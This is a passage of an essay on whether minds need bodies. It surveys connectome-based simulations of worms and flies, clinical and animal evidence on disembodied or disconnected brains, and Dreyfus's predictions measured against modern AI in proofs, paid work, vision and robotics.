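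These models combine measurements from many worms, so at best they show how worms in general behave, not how a particular worm does. The 1986 wiring diagram combined images from five animals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A general model is enough for most biologists, but preserving an individual mind requires methods that capture individual differences, and building these models doesn't test such methods.

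### From a fly's brain to its body

The fruit fly is a harder test, with a brain of roughly 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a nearly complete connectome of one female fly's brain into a working model with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model includes about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, just above the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require for calling a model "whole brain".

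In this simple model, each neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by one constant, with a plus sign if the connection excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. Shiu and colleagues used a known feeding circuit to set the constant, so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

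They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to sugar, water, bitter tastes or a touch on the antennae, and which neurons the fly needed for feeding or grooming. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91 percent of 164 predictions. Because the model had only one adjustable number and no neuromodulators, this suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal of these behaviours. The result may not carry over to people. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

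The 2024 model had no body, so "feeding" meant only that the right motor neurons fired. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of the model controlling a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust from its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. The body, which another research group had already published, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds the software goes through four steps:

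1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts it into instructions for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

The third step involves the most guesswork. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and they work in groups. Eon uses only a handful. Two steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and others trigger grooming. The developers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They used separate controllers trained to imitate how flies walk, instead of simulating the circuits that coordinate the legs. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel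 and pedals without simulating the engine.

Eon acknowledges other limitations. The virtual fly has a model of the visual system, but what it sees has little effect on what it does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, so the fly doesn't lose interest in food once it has eaten enough. Eon says the results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to produce all of a fly's behaviour. It also describes the connection between brain and body as a difficult scientific problem, which counts against Mandelbaum's view that adding a body would be a small obstacle.

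A better map can remove some of the guesswork. On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus announced the publication of a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system. It covers the 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map so far. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for simulations because it carries commands to the body and sensations back to the brain. A model based on this map could use the fly's own circuits for some of the work that Eon gave to trained controllers.

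*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents a second map that joins brain and cord. It puts the number of synaptic connections in a fly at about a hundred million, compared with a thousand to ten thousand in the worms and sea squirts that already had complete connectomes.

Neither map is a finished model. Mineault points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Modellers have to measure, guess or fit these values. They also have to connect the nerves at the edge of the map to the muscles and sense organs beyond it.

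### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the neuroscientist Bing Brunton and her colleagues posted a preprint showing how misleading a simulated walking fly can be. They connected a simulation of a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fruit fly's body and trained the combination to walk. They called it a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

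According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the fly's body sends sensory information to the worm's connectome, which activates its motor neurons in response. In a real worm, these neurons would bend the body from side to side. In the sphinx, an artificial neural network converts their activity into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. After training, the worm's connectome could make the fly walk realistically.

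A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a plan for six-legged walking. The walking must come from the trained network and the mechanics of the fly's body. The connectome only has to respond to sensory input with activity varied enough for the trained network to use. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, says that even 300 neurons provide enough variety. The bucket of water that Müller and Hoffmann discuss plays the same role.

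*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* had already described a legged robot controlled through a simulation of a worm's 302 neurons. Brunton and her colleagues used a similar mismatch between nervous system and body to warn about how to interpret such models.

Under the 2008 roadmap's test for an emulation, the model's internal rule F must match the brain's rule f. Suppose a trained network h converts the model's internal state x into movements O = h(x). If h is flexible enough, training can produce good walking with many different rules F, including a worm's. Good walking then shows that the training worked, but not that F matches the rule in a fly's brain.

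This criticism applies to Eon's fly, but more to its walking than to its grooming. Separate controllers coordinate the legs, so the walking is no evidence that Eon copied a brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body in this way might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than that. The grooming is better evidence because, although Eon's developers chose which neurons detect dust and which trigger grooming, the path between them comes from the connectome, and Shiu's earlier experiments had tested that circuit in real flies. Shiu agrees that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

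The publication of the male connectome led to many amateur projects with the same weakness. One video showed a virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator said the system had learned one track too closely, couldn't play others and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some involved so much training on top of the connectome that the connectome was "beside the point".

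### Tests that would be harder to pass

The most direct way to test whether a connectome's wiring is responsible for a behaviour is to replace the connectome with a random network or another animal's, repeat the training, and compare the results. If the replacement does just as well, the original wiring was not responsible. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an adult fly's connectome as the structure of a network that controls a simulated fly body. Their system walks, but only such comparisons can show how much the fly's particular wiring contributes.

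A second test is to interfere with individual parts. If silencing a type of neuron makes real flies stop turning left, silencing it in the model should do the same. The model has to fail in the same way as the animal, not just get worse, because damage to almost any trained system makes it worse. When BAAIWorm's developers removed its synapses, for example, the worm had trouble moving forward, but a network trained to move an imaginary animal, such as a sphinx, would probably have trouble too if it lost half its connections.

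Cowley and colleagues built this requirement into a model of fly courtship in 2024. They recorded 459 pairs of flies, and in different groups of males they silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron. Their model has one unit for each type. Whenever they trained it on a male with a silenced type, they set the corresponding unit to zero, so the model had to learn what each type contributed. They compared its units with recordings from five of these types in living flies. The correlation was 35 percent, although the model had learned only from behaviour. This is some evidence that the model's parts correspond to the fly's, which a video of a walking fly can't provide, but the model is still far from a copy.

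Researchers can also test a model in situations outside its training, as the Beat Saber fly's failure on new tracks illustrates. For an emulated person, memory would be a strong test. If the emulation could say where the original person had hidden a key, and nobody else knew, the answer would have to come from the copied brain rather than from a trained connection to the body.

Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests that combine predictions of neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to controlled interference. No such standard exists yet, although Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Until there is a standard, "uploaded" can mean anything from a controller with some biological wiring to a copy of an individual brain. Even a model that passed all these tests might not be conscious, because the tests compare only what the model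 and the brain do.

### Whether any body will do

Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a faithful emulation needs a body. If it does, they ask whether a generic body would be enough, or whether preserving someone's identity and memories would require the physical and biochemical features of their original body.

They say that a brain model must interact with an environment to produce meaningful behaviour, but that a virtual body and world can make this possible. They compare the connection between the model and its virtual body to a cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals for the nervous system. An emulated brain could adapt to this connection, as people adapt to implants, and engineers could also improve the connection to suit the brain. They consider it a strictly empirical question which biological details an emulation must include. Many current models still lack a body, so there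 is little evidence to answer it.

Linssen and Lemmens argue more firmly that even an uploaded person would need a body. Maps of the body and the senses occur throughout the human brain, including areas involved in planning and memory, and the same networks contribute to perception, movement and abstract thought. Linssen and Lemmens infer that the brain's distinctively human abilities can't exist without the parts that deal with the body. Their argument is a good reason to copy the whole brain and not just the areas that seem most intellectual. It doesn't show that a complete brain would stop thinking without signals from a body, because the areas that deal with the body would still be there.

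If an emulation needs a body, the body probably doesn't have to be an exact replica. People adapt quickly to controlling a robot through a camera and begin to feel that they are where the robot is. When an experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin responds as if the operator were in danger. Linssen and Lemmens also report that delays spoil this feeling, as does a mismatch between where an object appears and where it seems to touch the body. A generic body would therefore need fast, consistent signals more than it would need to look like the original.

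The virtual body would probably also need to be roughly human. Someone with a virtual snake's body would have to produce waves of movement along it, and the human nervous system has no circuits for that. Linssen and Lemmens suggest that engineers might supply suitable circuits with each new body, but they call this speculative.

Preserving a particular person's character is a stricter requirement. Suppose someone has been restless all their life because of an overactive thyroid. In a generic body with average hormone levels, their emulation might have all their memories but be noticeably calmer. Whether that would make it a different person is open to argument, since nobody thinks that treating an overactive thyroid replaces the patient. But if the person wanted to stay restless, technicians would have to set the emulation's hormone levels to match the person's own, which would require a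 blood test as well as a brain scan.

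## Minds with reduced or disconnected bodies

Cosmelli and Thompson mention a direct way to find out how much the body contributes to consciousness: ask how much of the body a person could lose and still be conscious. Nobody could deliberately test this on people, but illness, injury, sleep and surgery can partly remove or disconnect the body, and researchers have gone further with animal brains.

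If the body is a constitutive part of the mind, losing enough of the body should take away part of the mind too. If the body only keeps the brain alive and sends it signals, the mind should survive as long as the brain works normally. These predictions are hard to test against each other because losing part of the body usually changes the brain as well.

### Losing movement and sensation

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a brainstem stroke that destroys the pathways from the brain to the muscles. The person is awake but can move little except their eyes. Thinking and perceiving should fade in this condition if they depend on acting from moment to moment, but should continue if they depend only on the brain, most of which is undamaged.

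People with locked-in syndrome can answer questions by blinking or looking up. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking one eye while an assistant recited the alphabet. Intelligence, memory and consciousness can therefore survive the loss of nearly all movement. Noë could answer that perceiving requires only practical knowledge of how movements would change what we sense, which a paralysed person may keep. People with the syndrome can also usually still hear, see and feel touch, so they have lost much more movement than sensation.

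After a complete spinal injury in the neck, the brain can no longer move the limbs and trunk, and it receives almost no feeling from them. Theories that trace emotion to bodily arousal predict that emotions weaken after such an injury, and weaken more the higher the injury is. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries and found roughly this pattern for anger and fear. But in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, some stronger than before the injury. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they used to feel, so neither is very good evidence about small changes, but they do make it unlikely that emotion disappears when most bodily sensation does.

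### Dreaming

A dreaming person lies nearly still and takes in little of the room, yet may be having vivid experiences. Neuroscientists call this "disconnected consciousness". It should be possible if the brain produces experience by itself. Dreams are a good reason to reject the simplest form of the view that experience consists in dealing with one's surroundings, because disconnected consciousness should not be possible if that view is right.

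Zilio (2022), in *A Ghost in the Shell or an Anatomically Constrained Phenomenon?*, argues that every experience has a point of reference, which he calls the "spatiotemporal body", following the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Things in a dream still appear to the left or right of the dreamer, near or far. Even people who seem to leave their bodies report looking down on the room from a particular place. Zilio also points out that signals from inside the body continue during sleep, and that a sleeping brain does not completely shut out its surroundings.

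This protects the embodied view but concedes a lot. Zilio accepts that consciousness "does not seem to require an anatomical body per se", and an emulation in a virtual world would have a point of view too. His claim is also hard to test, because no report from a brain in a vat could count against it. Even if the brain had lost its sense of position and orientation, he says, it would not have lost its spatiotemporal body if it still experienced anything at all.

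### Recognizing actions one has never performed

When we watch someone wave, our brains prepare the movements we would use to wave ourselves. According to an influential theory, we understand what the other person is doing through this silent imitation, known as motor simulation. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains how researchers can test such theories by studying people born without arms. These people should be measurably worse at understanding hand actions if that understanding depends on simulating them, but as good as anyone else if vision is enough.

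Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people with missing or shortened arms. Three had no arms, and the other five had short or partial limbs, including one person with working hands just below the shoulders. They watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing a guitar, in clips that lengthened in 14 steps from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds. The eight needed a median of 4.3 steps to recognize an action, compared with 4.7 for 27 people with ordinary arms, so they did at least as well as the comparison group.

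The result changed when the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots, one for each main joint. Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed 20 arm actions and 20 mainly leg actions.

| Group | Arm actions recognized (median, out of 20) | Leg actions recognized (median, out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people with atypical arms but with legs | 10 | 18 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 |

The eighth person also had no legs, and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed the same arm actions as ordinary video, almost everyone recognized almost all of them, so the dots had caused the difficulty. They had concluded from an earlier study of five of the eight that vision was sufficient even with the dots, but changed their minds after studying more people and doing a new analysis. They now suggest that we normally recognize actions by sight and use motor simulation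 as a backup, perhaps because it keeps a brief movement in memory while we work out what it was.

Studies of other groups give similar results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysed faces recognize expressions efficiently. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* finds that people with paralysed legs recognize the sounds of leg actions as well as other people do, although earlier studies had found them less sensitive to moving dots.

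A study of a man born without arms also casts doubt on a standard sign of motor simulation. People take longer to judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, and psychologists had inferred that they imagine moving their own hand into that position. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports that the man, who had never even felt as if he had hands, was as fast and accurate as other people, and that awkward positions slowed him down in the same way.

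People born without arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, as Vannuscorps and Caramazza acknowledge, so the experiments don't prove that everyone else understands hand actions without simulating them. But they do show that a human brain can understand these actions without having performed them. The help that simulation gives with the dots comes from the brain's motor system, which would be included in a copy of the brain of someone who grew up with arms.

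### What paralysis and sleep leave in place

In all of these people, the brain is still connected to a living body. Their hearts and lungs supply the brain with oxygen, their livers and glands regulate its fuel, and their kidneys keep its salt and water in balance. Hormones reach the brain through the blood. Even after a complete spinal cord injury in the neck, the vagus nerve still links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut, because it runs outside the spinal cord.

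The evidence from these people therefore counts against the view that a mind needs limbs or continual movement, but hardly at all against Thompson and Cosmelli, whose brain-in-a-vat argument is about the regulation of life. Testing their view would require cutting the brain off from the internal organs as well.

### Cortex that surgeons have disconnected

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, which cuts all the connections between one hemisphere's cortex and the rest of the brain. The disconnected cortex stays in the skull with its blood supply, but it can no longer send commands and receives no signals from the senses, except in some cases smell. The other hemisphere remains connected, and the child wakes up, talks and often lives well.

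The isolated half might be having something like a dream if cortex can produce experience by itself, but it should have no experience if that also requires contact with the body or with the deeper parts of the brain that regulate the body. Two small brain-scanning studies found that networks of activity persist in the isolated half, and one of them raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". But such networks can also persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma.

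In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Anil Seth, studied ten children who had surgery to disconnect either a whole hemisphere (seven children) or a large part of one (three children). They recorded electrical activity from the children's scalps during wakefulness, before the operation and again between seven months and three years after it.

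Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, then roughly

P(f) = C × f^β

where C is a constant and β, the exponent, is a negative number. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. If β is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth, so slow waves dominate more. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. It also gives sensible results for people who are conscious but can't show it, such as those with locked-in syndrome.

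After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex fell in all ten children. It lay between the values recorded in 44 healthy children during the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the exponent of the connected hemisphere remained close to waking values. The isolated half of the cortex seemed to have been in a kind of deep sleep for months or years, even while the child was awake.

Colombo and colleagues regard this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. They could not test awareness itself, because the isolated cortex has no way to answer questions. People can also be conscious during deep sleep. In studies that repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, they reported a dream after 12 to 45 percent of awakenings. The isolated cortex also differed from normal sleeping cortex. Its slow waves were weaker and longer, and it lacked sleep spindles,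 short bursts that depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Weak, shallow slow waves tend to accompany reports of no experience, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but electrodes on the scalp could have missed a small region that was more awake.

The operation cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem as well as from the body. The healthy hemisphere also loses its connections to the other hemisphere but stays awake, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. The finding is a good reason not to emulate a cortex alone. It fits Thompson and Cosmelli's suggestion that being conscious at all depends on structures below the cortex, but the operation doesn't show whether those structures would keep a cortex awake without a body.

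### Pig brains on a pump

If a brain needs only nourishment, a pump and suitable blood should keep it active, but if it also needs continual exchange with other organs, they should fail to do so, or at least fail sooner.

In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) took brains from pigs killed for food and, starting four hours after death, pumped a blood substitute through them at body temperature for six hours. The brains used oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin. Neurons in slices cut from the brains afterwards could still fire. But electrodes on the surface of the brains never detected the coordinated activity that goes with awareness.

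The commentary *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* treats these as real brains in vats. Even if they are, they provide little evidence about whether such a brain could have a mind, because the fluid contained drugs that block neurons' activity. The researchers were also ready to cool or anaesthetize any brain that showed coordinated signals, to avoid the risk of making it suffer.

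Later experiments did produce such signals. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, used a fluid based on whole blood and connected the brains within about a quarter of an hour. Alpha and beta waves, faster rhythms common in waking brains, soon appeared. In four of five brains, these waves stopped after three to five hours. When the researchers added a working pig liver to the circuit for another five brains, the waves lasted the full six hours in all five.

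With a liver in the circuit, brain waves could return even after the brain had gone 50 minutes without blood. They did not return after four hours without blood, which was the delay in the 2019 experiment. That delay might therefore be enough to explain why the brains in the 2019 experiment showed no waves, regardless of the blocking drugs.

This result is close to Cosmelli and Thompson's prediction that a vat would need substitutes for organs, but it is equally consistent with organs having only a causal role. The blood in the circuits with a liver contained more of a ketone, a fuel that the brain can use instead of glucose. If ketones explain the benefit, a technician might be able to supply them without a liver. Guo and colleagues didn't test this and describe their study as exploratory.

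Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, left the brain in the head. They clamped the great vessels near the heart in two anaesthetized pigs, so that a computer-controlled pump supplied blood to the head and almost none reached the rest of the body. The pump imitated each animal's own pulse. The brain's electrical activity hardly changed for up to five hours.

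The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that a brain can do without working organs for a few hours. The researchers replaced lost blood with up to 1.6 litres from other pigs, whose livers and kidneys had already processed it, and the brain remained attached to the spinal cord. The experiment suggests that a brain needs what organs do for its blood, but that for a few hours it makes little difference if those organs are another animal's.

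None of the three experiments measured experience. Guo and colleagues say that scientists associate alpha and beta waves with consciousness, but doctors also see alpha waves in some coma patients. Shariff and colleagues' pigs were under anaesthesia throughout. The experiments show what keeps a living brain electrically active, and a brain needs electrical activity to have a mind, but that activity does not prove that it has one.

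### Neurons that learn to play Pong

Neurons in a dish have never had a body, so they should not learn if learning requires a living one. But if learning requires only feedback from an environment that responds to their activity, a simple virtual world might be enough.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of mouse and human neurons to a version of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle hits a ball. According to *Playing Brains*, each culture had about a million cells. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position through the place and rate of their pulses. Activity in one area of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The cells received a brief, regular pulse from all the electrodes when the paddle hit the ball, and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Kagan and colleagues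 expected the neurons to change their activity in ways that avoided the unpredictable input.

They compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. The cultures' rallies grew longer, but rallies did not lengthen in dishes without cells or when random noise drove the paddle. The human neurons performed worse than these controls at first but better later. In a further experiment, cultures that received information about the ball but no signal for hits or misses didn't improve. Cultures that received a pause instead of random stimulation after a miss didn't improve significantly either. Performance did not build up over three days of testing, so the neurons seem to have adapted within each session without acquiring a lasting skill.

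The experiment supports the embodied view in that the neurons needed a closed loop to learn. But it counts against the claim that a mind needs a living body, because the neurons' only "body" was a paddle on a screen. An enactivist can point out that the neurons were alive and that technicians kept them alive. The experiment can't show whether simulated neurons would learn in the same way.

The word "sentience" in the title suggests more than the experiment could show. Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The cultures may well meet that definition, but the experiment did not measure whether they felt anything.

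### Effects in the psychology laboratory

Much of the popular case for embodied cognition comes from experiments on healthy people, and some of the best-known results have not held up. One is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People read sentences such as "Art gave you the pen" and moved a hand towards or away from themselves to indicate whether each sentence made sense. They seemed to respond faster when their movement matched the one described. The effect should be reliable if understanding a sentence involves simulating the action, but there is no particular reason to expect it if words get their meaning in some other way.

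In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2022), Richard Morey and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. This removes one of the standard pieces of evidence for embodied cognition and makes similar findings from small, unrepeated studies harder to trust. It doesn't refute embodied cognition as a whole, or even every claim about language and movement.

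The evidence on facial feedback is better. In a 1988 experiment, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. A 2016 replication in 17 laboratories did not find this effect. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (Nicholas Coles and colleagues, 2022) describes a new test that supporters and critics of the idea designed together, with 3,878 participants in 19 countries. People felt happier when they copied a smiling face or moved their own muscles into a smile. The evidence was less conclusive when they held a pen in their mouths.

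Deliberate smiling therefore seems to affect mood, but people know when they are doing it, and that knowledge could be part of the cause. The pen task was meant to rule out this explanation, and it gave the weakest result. At most, the study shows that the face influences feelings. It gives no reason to think that the face is part of them, or that signals from a simulated face would work less well.

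An experiment on mice gives much stronger evidence that the body can change an emotional state. A frightened animal's heart beats faster, but it is hard to tell whether the racing heart adds to the fear. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Brian Hsueh and colleagues (2023) made the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light and fitted the mice with small vests that flashed light through the skin. They could then raise the heart rate to up to 900 beats a minute while the mice moved freely.

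If bodily arousal contributes to emotion rather than only following from it, pacing the heart faster should make the mice behave more anxiously. It did, but only in risky situations. They avoided exposed places more, and they sought water less when pressing a lever for it sometimes brought a shock. The researchers found that an area in the posterior insula, a region that receives signals from inside the body, responded to the pacing. When they suppressed its activity, the paced mice behaved less anxiously.

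An embodied theorist can say that anxiety involves the brain, the body and the surroundings together, because the change began in the heart and its effect depended on where the animal was. A defender of the brain-based view can reply that the heart affected behaviour through the insula. When the researchers suppressed the insula, the anxious behaviour weakened even though the heart still raced. This is what we would expect if the heart only sends a signal and the brain produces the anxiety.

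The experiment doesn't decide between these accounts. Reproducing the insula's response in a mouse with a normal heartbeat would help. If the mouse behaved just as anxiously, the heart would be replaceable, at least for that behaviour. The embodied theorist could still say that the heart is part of the process in ordinary mice, just as Clark argues that a brain area can be part of seeing even if a sophisticated enough vat could make up for its loss. The researchers also couldn't measure whether the mice felt anxious, only whether they behaved anxiously.

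Both accounts give the builders of an emulation a reason to let the simulated heart and brain affect each other, as Thompson and Cosmelli's argument already required. If human hearts affect the brain in a similar way, an emulated person whose simulated pulse never changed might take risks that the original person would have avoided.

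## Whether intelligence can arise without a body

The patients and animals in the previous section all had brains that developed in living bodies, and the neurons that played Pong were also alive. Language models are not alive and have never had bodies, so they are a more direct test of whether intelligent performance requires a body. Many recent models take in pictures as well as text, which gives them a little of what a body provides, but they can't walk round an object in a photograph to see the back.

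### What Dreyfus expected

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that machines without bodies would fail. He accepted that a computer has enough possible states to respond, in principle, to a seemingly endless range of situations. But he suggested that a computer, or a "brain in a bottle", might be unable to cope with new kinds of situation, because coping might depend on practical activity and therefore on having a body.

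Dreyfus drew his evidence from how people recognize things. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, and like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for water and pick up milk by mistake, your first sip tastes of neither. Dreyfus concluded that we start with a rough sense of the whole and use it to identify the details and decide which of them matter, rather than building up a scene from neutral details. He regarded this anticipation as characteristic of the body. He thought a programmed computer couldn't reproduce it, even with wheels and mechanical arms, because a computer has to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all.

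Dreyfus's most striking example was speech. People hear the same sound as different parts of words depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. The machines of the time could tell apart 20 to 100 sound patterns. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine to transcribe speech, and that further progress was unlikely.

Dreyfus later applied the argument to common sense. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) lists three problems that he identified in 1992: how to organize everyday knowledge so that a machine can draw conclusions from it, how to turn skills into statements of fact, and how to apply the relevant knowledge in a particular situation. For example, someone carrying a full cup upstairs notices a toy on the step and ignores the wallpaper, but a programmer could never finish listing everything that person ignores.

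Dreyfus thought skills were unsuited to being written down. In *Intelligence without Representation* (2002), which shares its main title with Brooks's paper, he argued that a skilled body doesn't store what it has learned as representations in the mind. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he concluded that a machine would find the same things significant as we do only if its program included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving.

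### Proofs and paid work

Dreyfus was wrong to assume that only a body could supply the context needed to recognize speech. Machines that transcribe speech are now common, and Mitchell lists speech recognition among the major successes of neural networks. But he was right about why the machines of 1972 had failed, because context does determine how we hear a sound. Neural networks learn the influence of context from examples, without anyone writing rules for it. In a language model, the numbers that represent the word "bank" change according to whether the surrounding words are about rivers or money. The whole therefore affects the parts, much as Dreyfus said it must, even though the model has no body.

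Mathematics provides another example. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its AI systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, earning a score equal to a silver medal. One, AlphaProof, combines a language model with learning by trial and error. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and people first had to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while reading the problems and writing their proofs in ordinary language.

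Dreyfus might have been less surprised by this than by dictation software, since he thought computers already handled logic and formal languages brilliantly. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one. At every stage there are far more correct steps than anyone could try, and almost none of them lead to a proof. Picking out the few that do is a mathematical form of the problem of relevance.

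Dreyfus also warned against treating each success as progress towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Success in a mathematics contest is open to this objection, but success at paid work is harder to dismiss because the work involves many kinds of task and clients leave a lot unsaid in their instructions.

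In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, ranging from architecture and product design to video animation and data analysis. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. AI has improved quickly since that first test, so the figure is not a limit on what models can do.

Even a perfect score would not amount to AGI, because the index includes only work that people can do remotely. But Dreyfus's argument would not lead us to expect a machine that has never had a body to solve Olympiad problems or complete even one of these projects to a professional standard.

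### Seeing and moving

AI models have often been weaker at things people find easy. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues gave four leading models simple pictures of lines and shapes. The models often miscounted how many times two lines crossed and sometimes couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. Newer models may do better.

A proponent of embodied cognition could reasonably expect this pattern, because people learn to see by moving around and handling things, while a model learns from pictures that people have taken. But we can't tell from such mistakes whether the models need bodies or only better training on images.

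Mitchell relates this kind of weakness to Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Perception and movement evolved so long ago that we do them well without noticing how hard they are.

Robots have nevertheless improved. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply by the AI researcher Seymour Papert, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people at ping-pong. It beat all the beginners it played and lost to all the advanced players.

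Driverless cars have progressed further. Mitchell began her 2021 paper with a list of failed predictions that they would be common by 2020, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The company's own studies have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But driverless cars have also made strange mistakes. In August 2023, a car from another company, Cruise, drove into wet concrete at a San Francisco construction site and got stuck.

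Almost any human driver would have seen that the road was under repair. The incident illustrates well what Dreyfus meant by failing to grasp a situation, but it doesn't show that the car failed for lack of a body, because it already had cameras, wheels and years of experience on real roads. Dreyfus could answer that a car doesn't have a body like ours, but language models don't have one either, and they can explain why nobody should drive on wet concrete.

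The order in which these abilities arrived also counts against Dreyfus. He quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted that engineers would automate flexible thought long before they automated equally flexible senses and limbs. Dreyfus replied that higher forms of intelligence might derive from lower ones, which would make Simon's order impossible. Simon was right about the order, although he was far too optimistic about dates and expected machines to do any human job within twenty years.

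### Thinking without senses

Good performance doesn't prove that a machine is thinking. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, and answered that they must connect to the world through the senses. The symbol for red, for example, would have to be linked to seeing red. Many researchers have since used this "symbol grounding problem" to argue that language models can't think or understand. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate in March 2023 on whether models need grounding in the senses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was among those who thought they do, and Chalmers was among those who did not.

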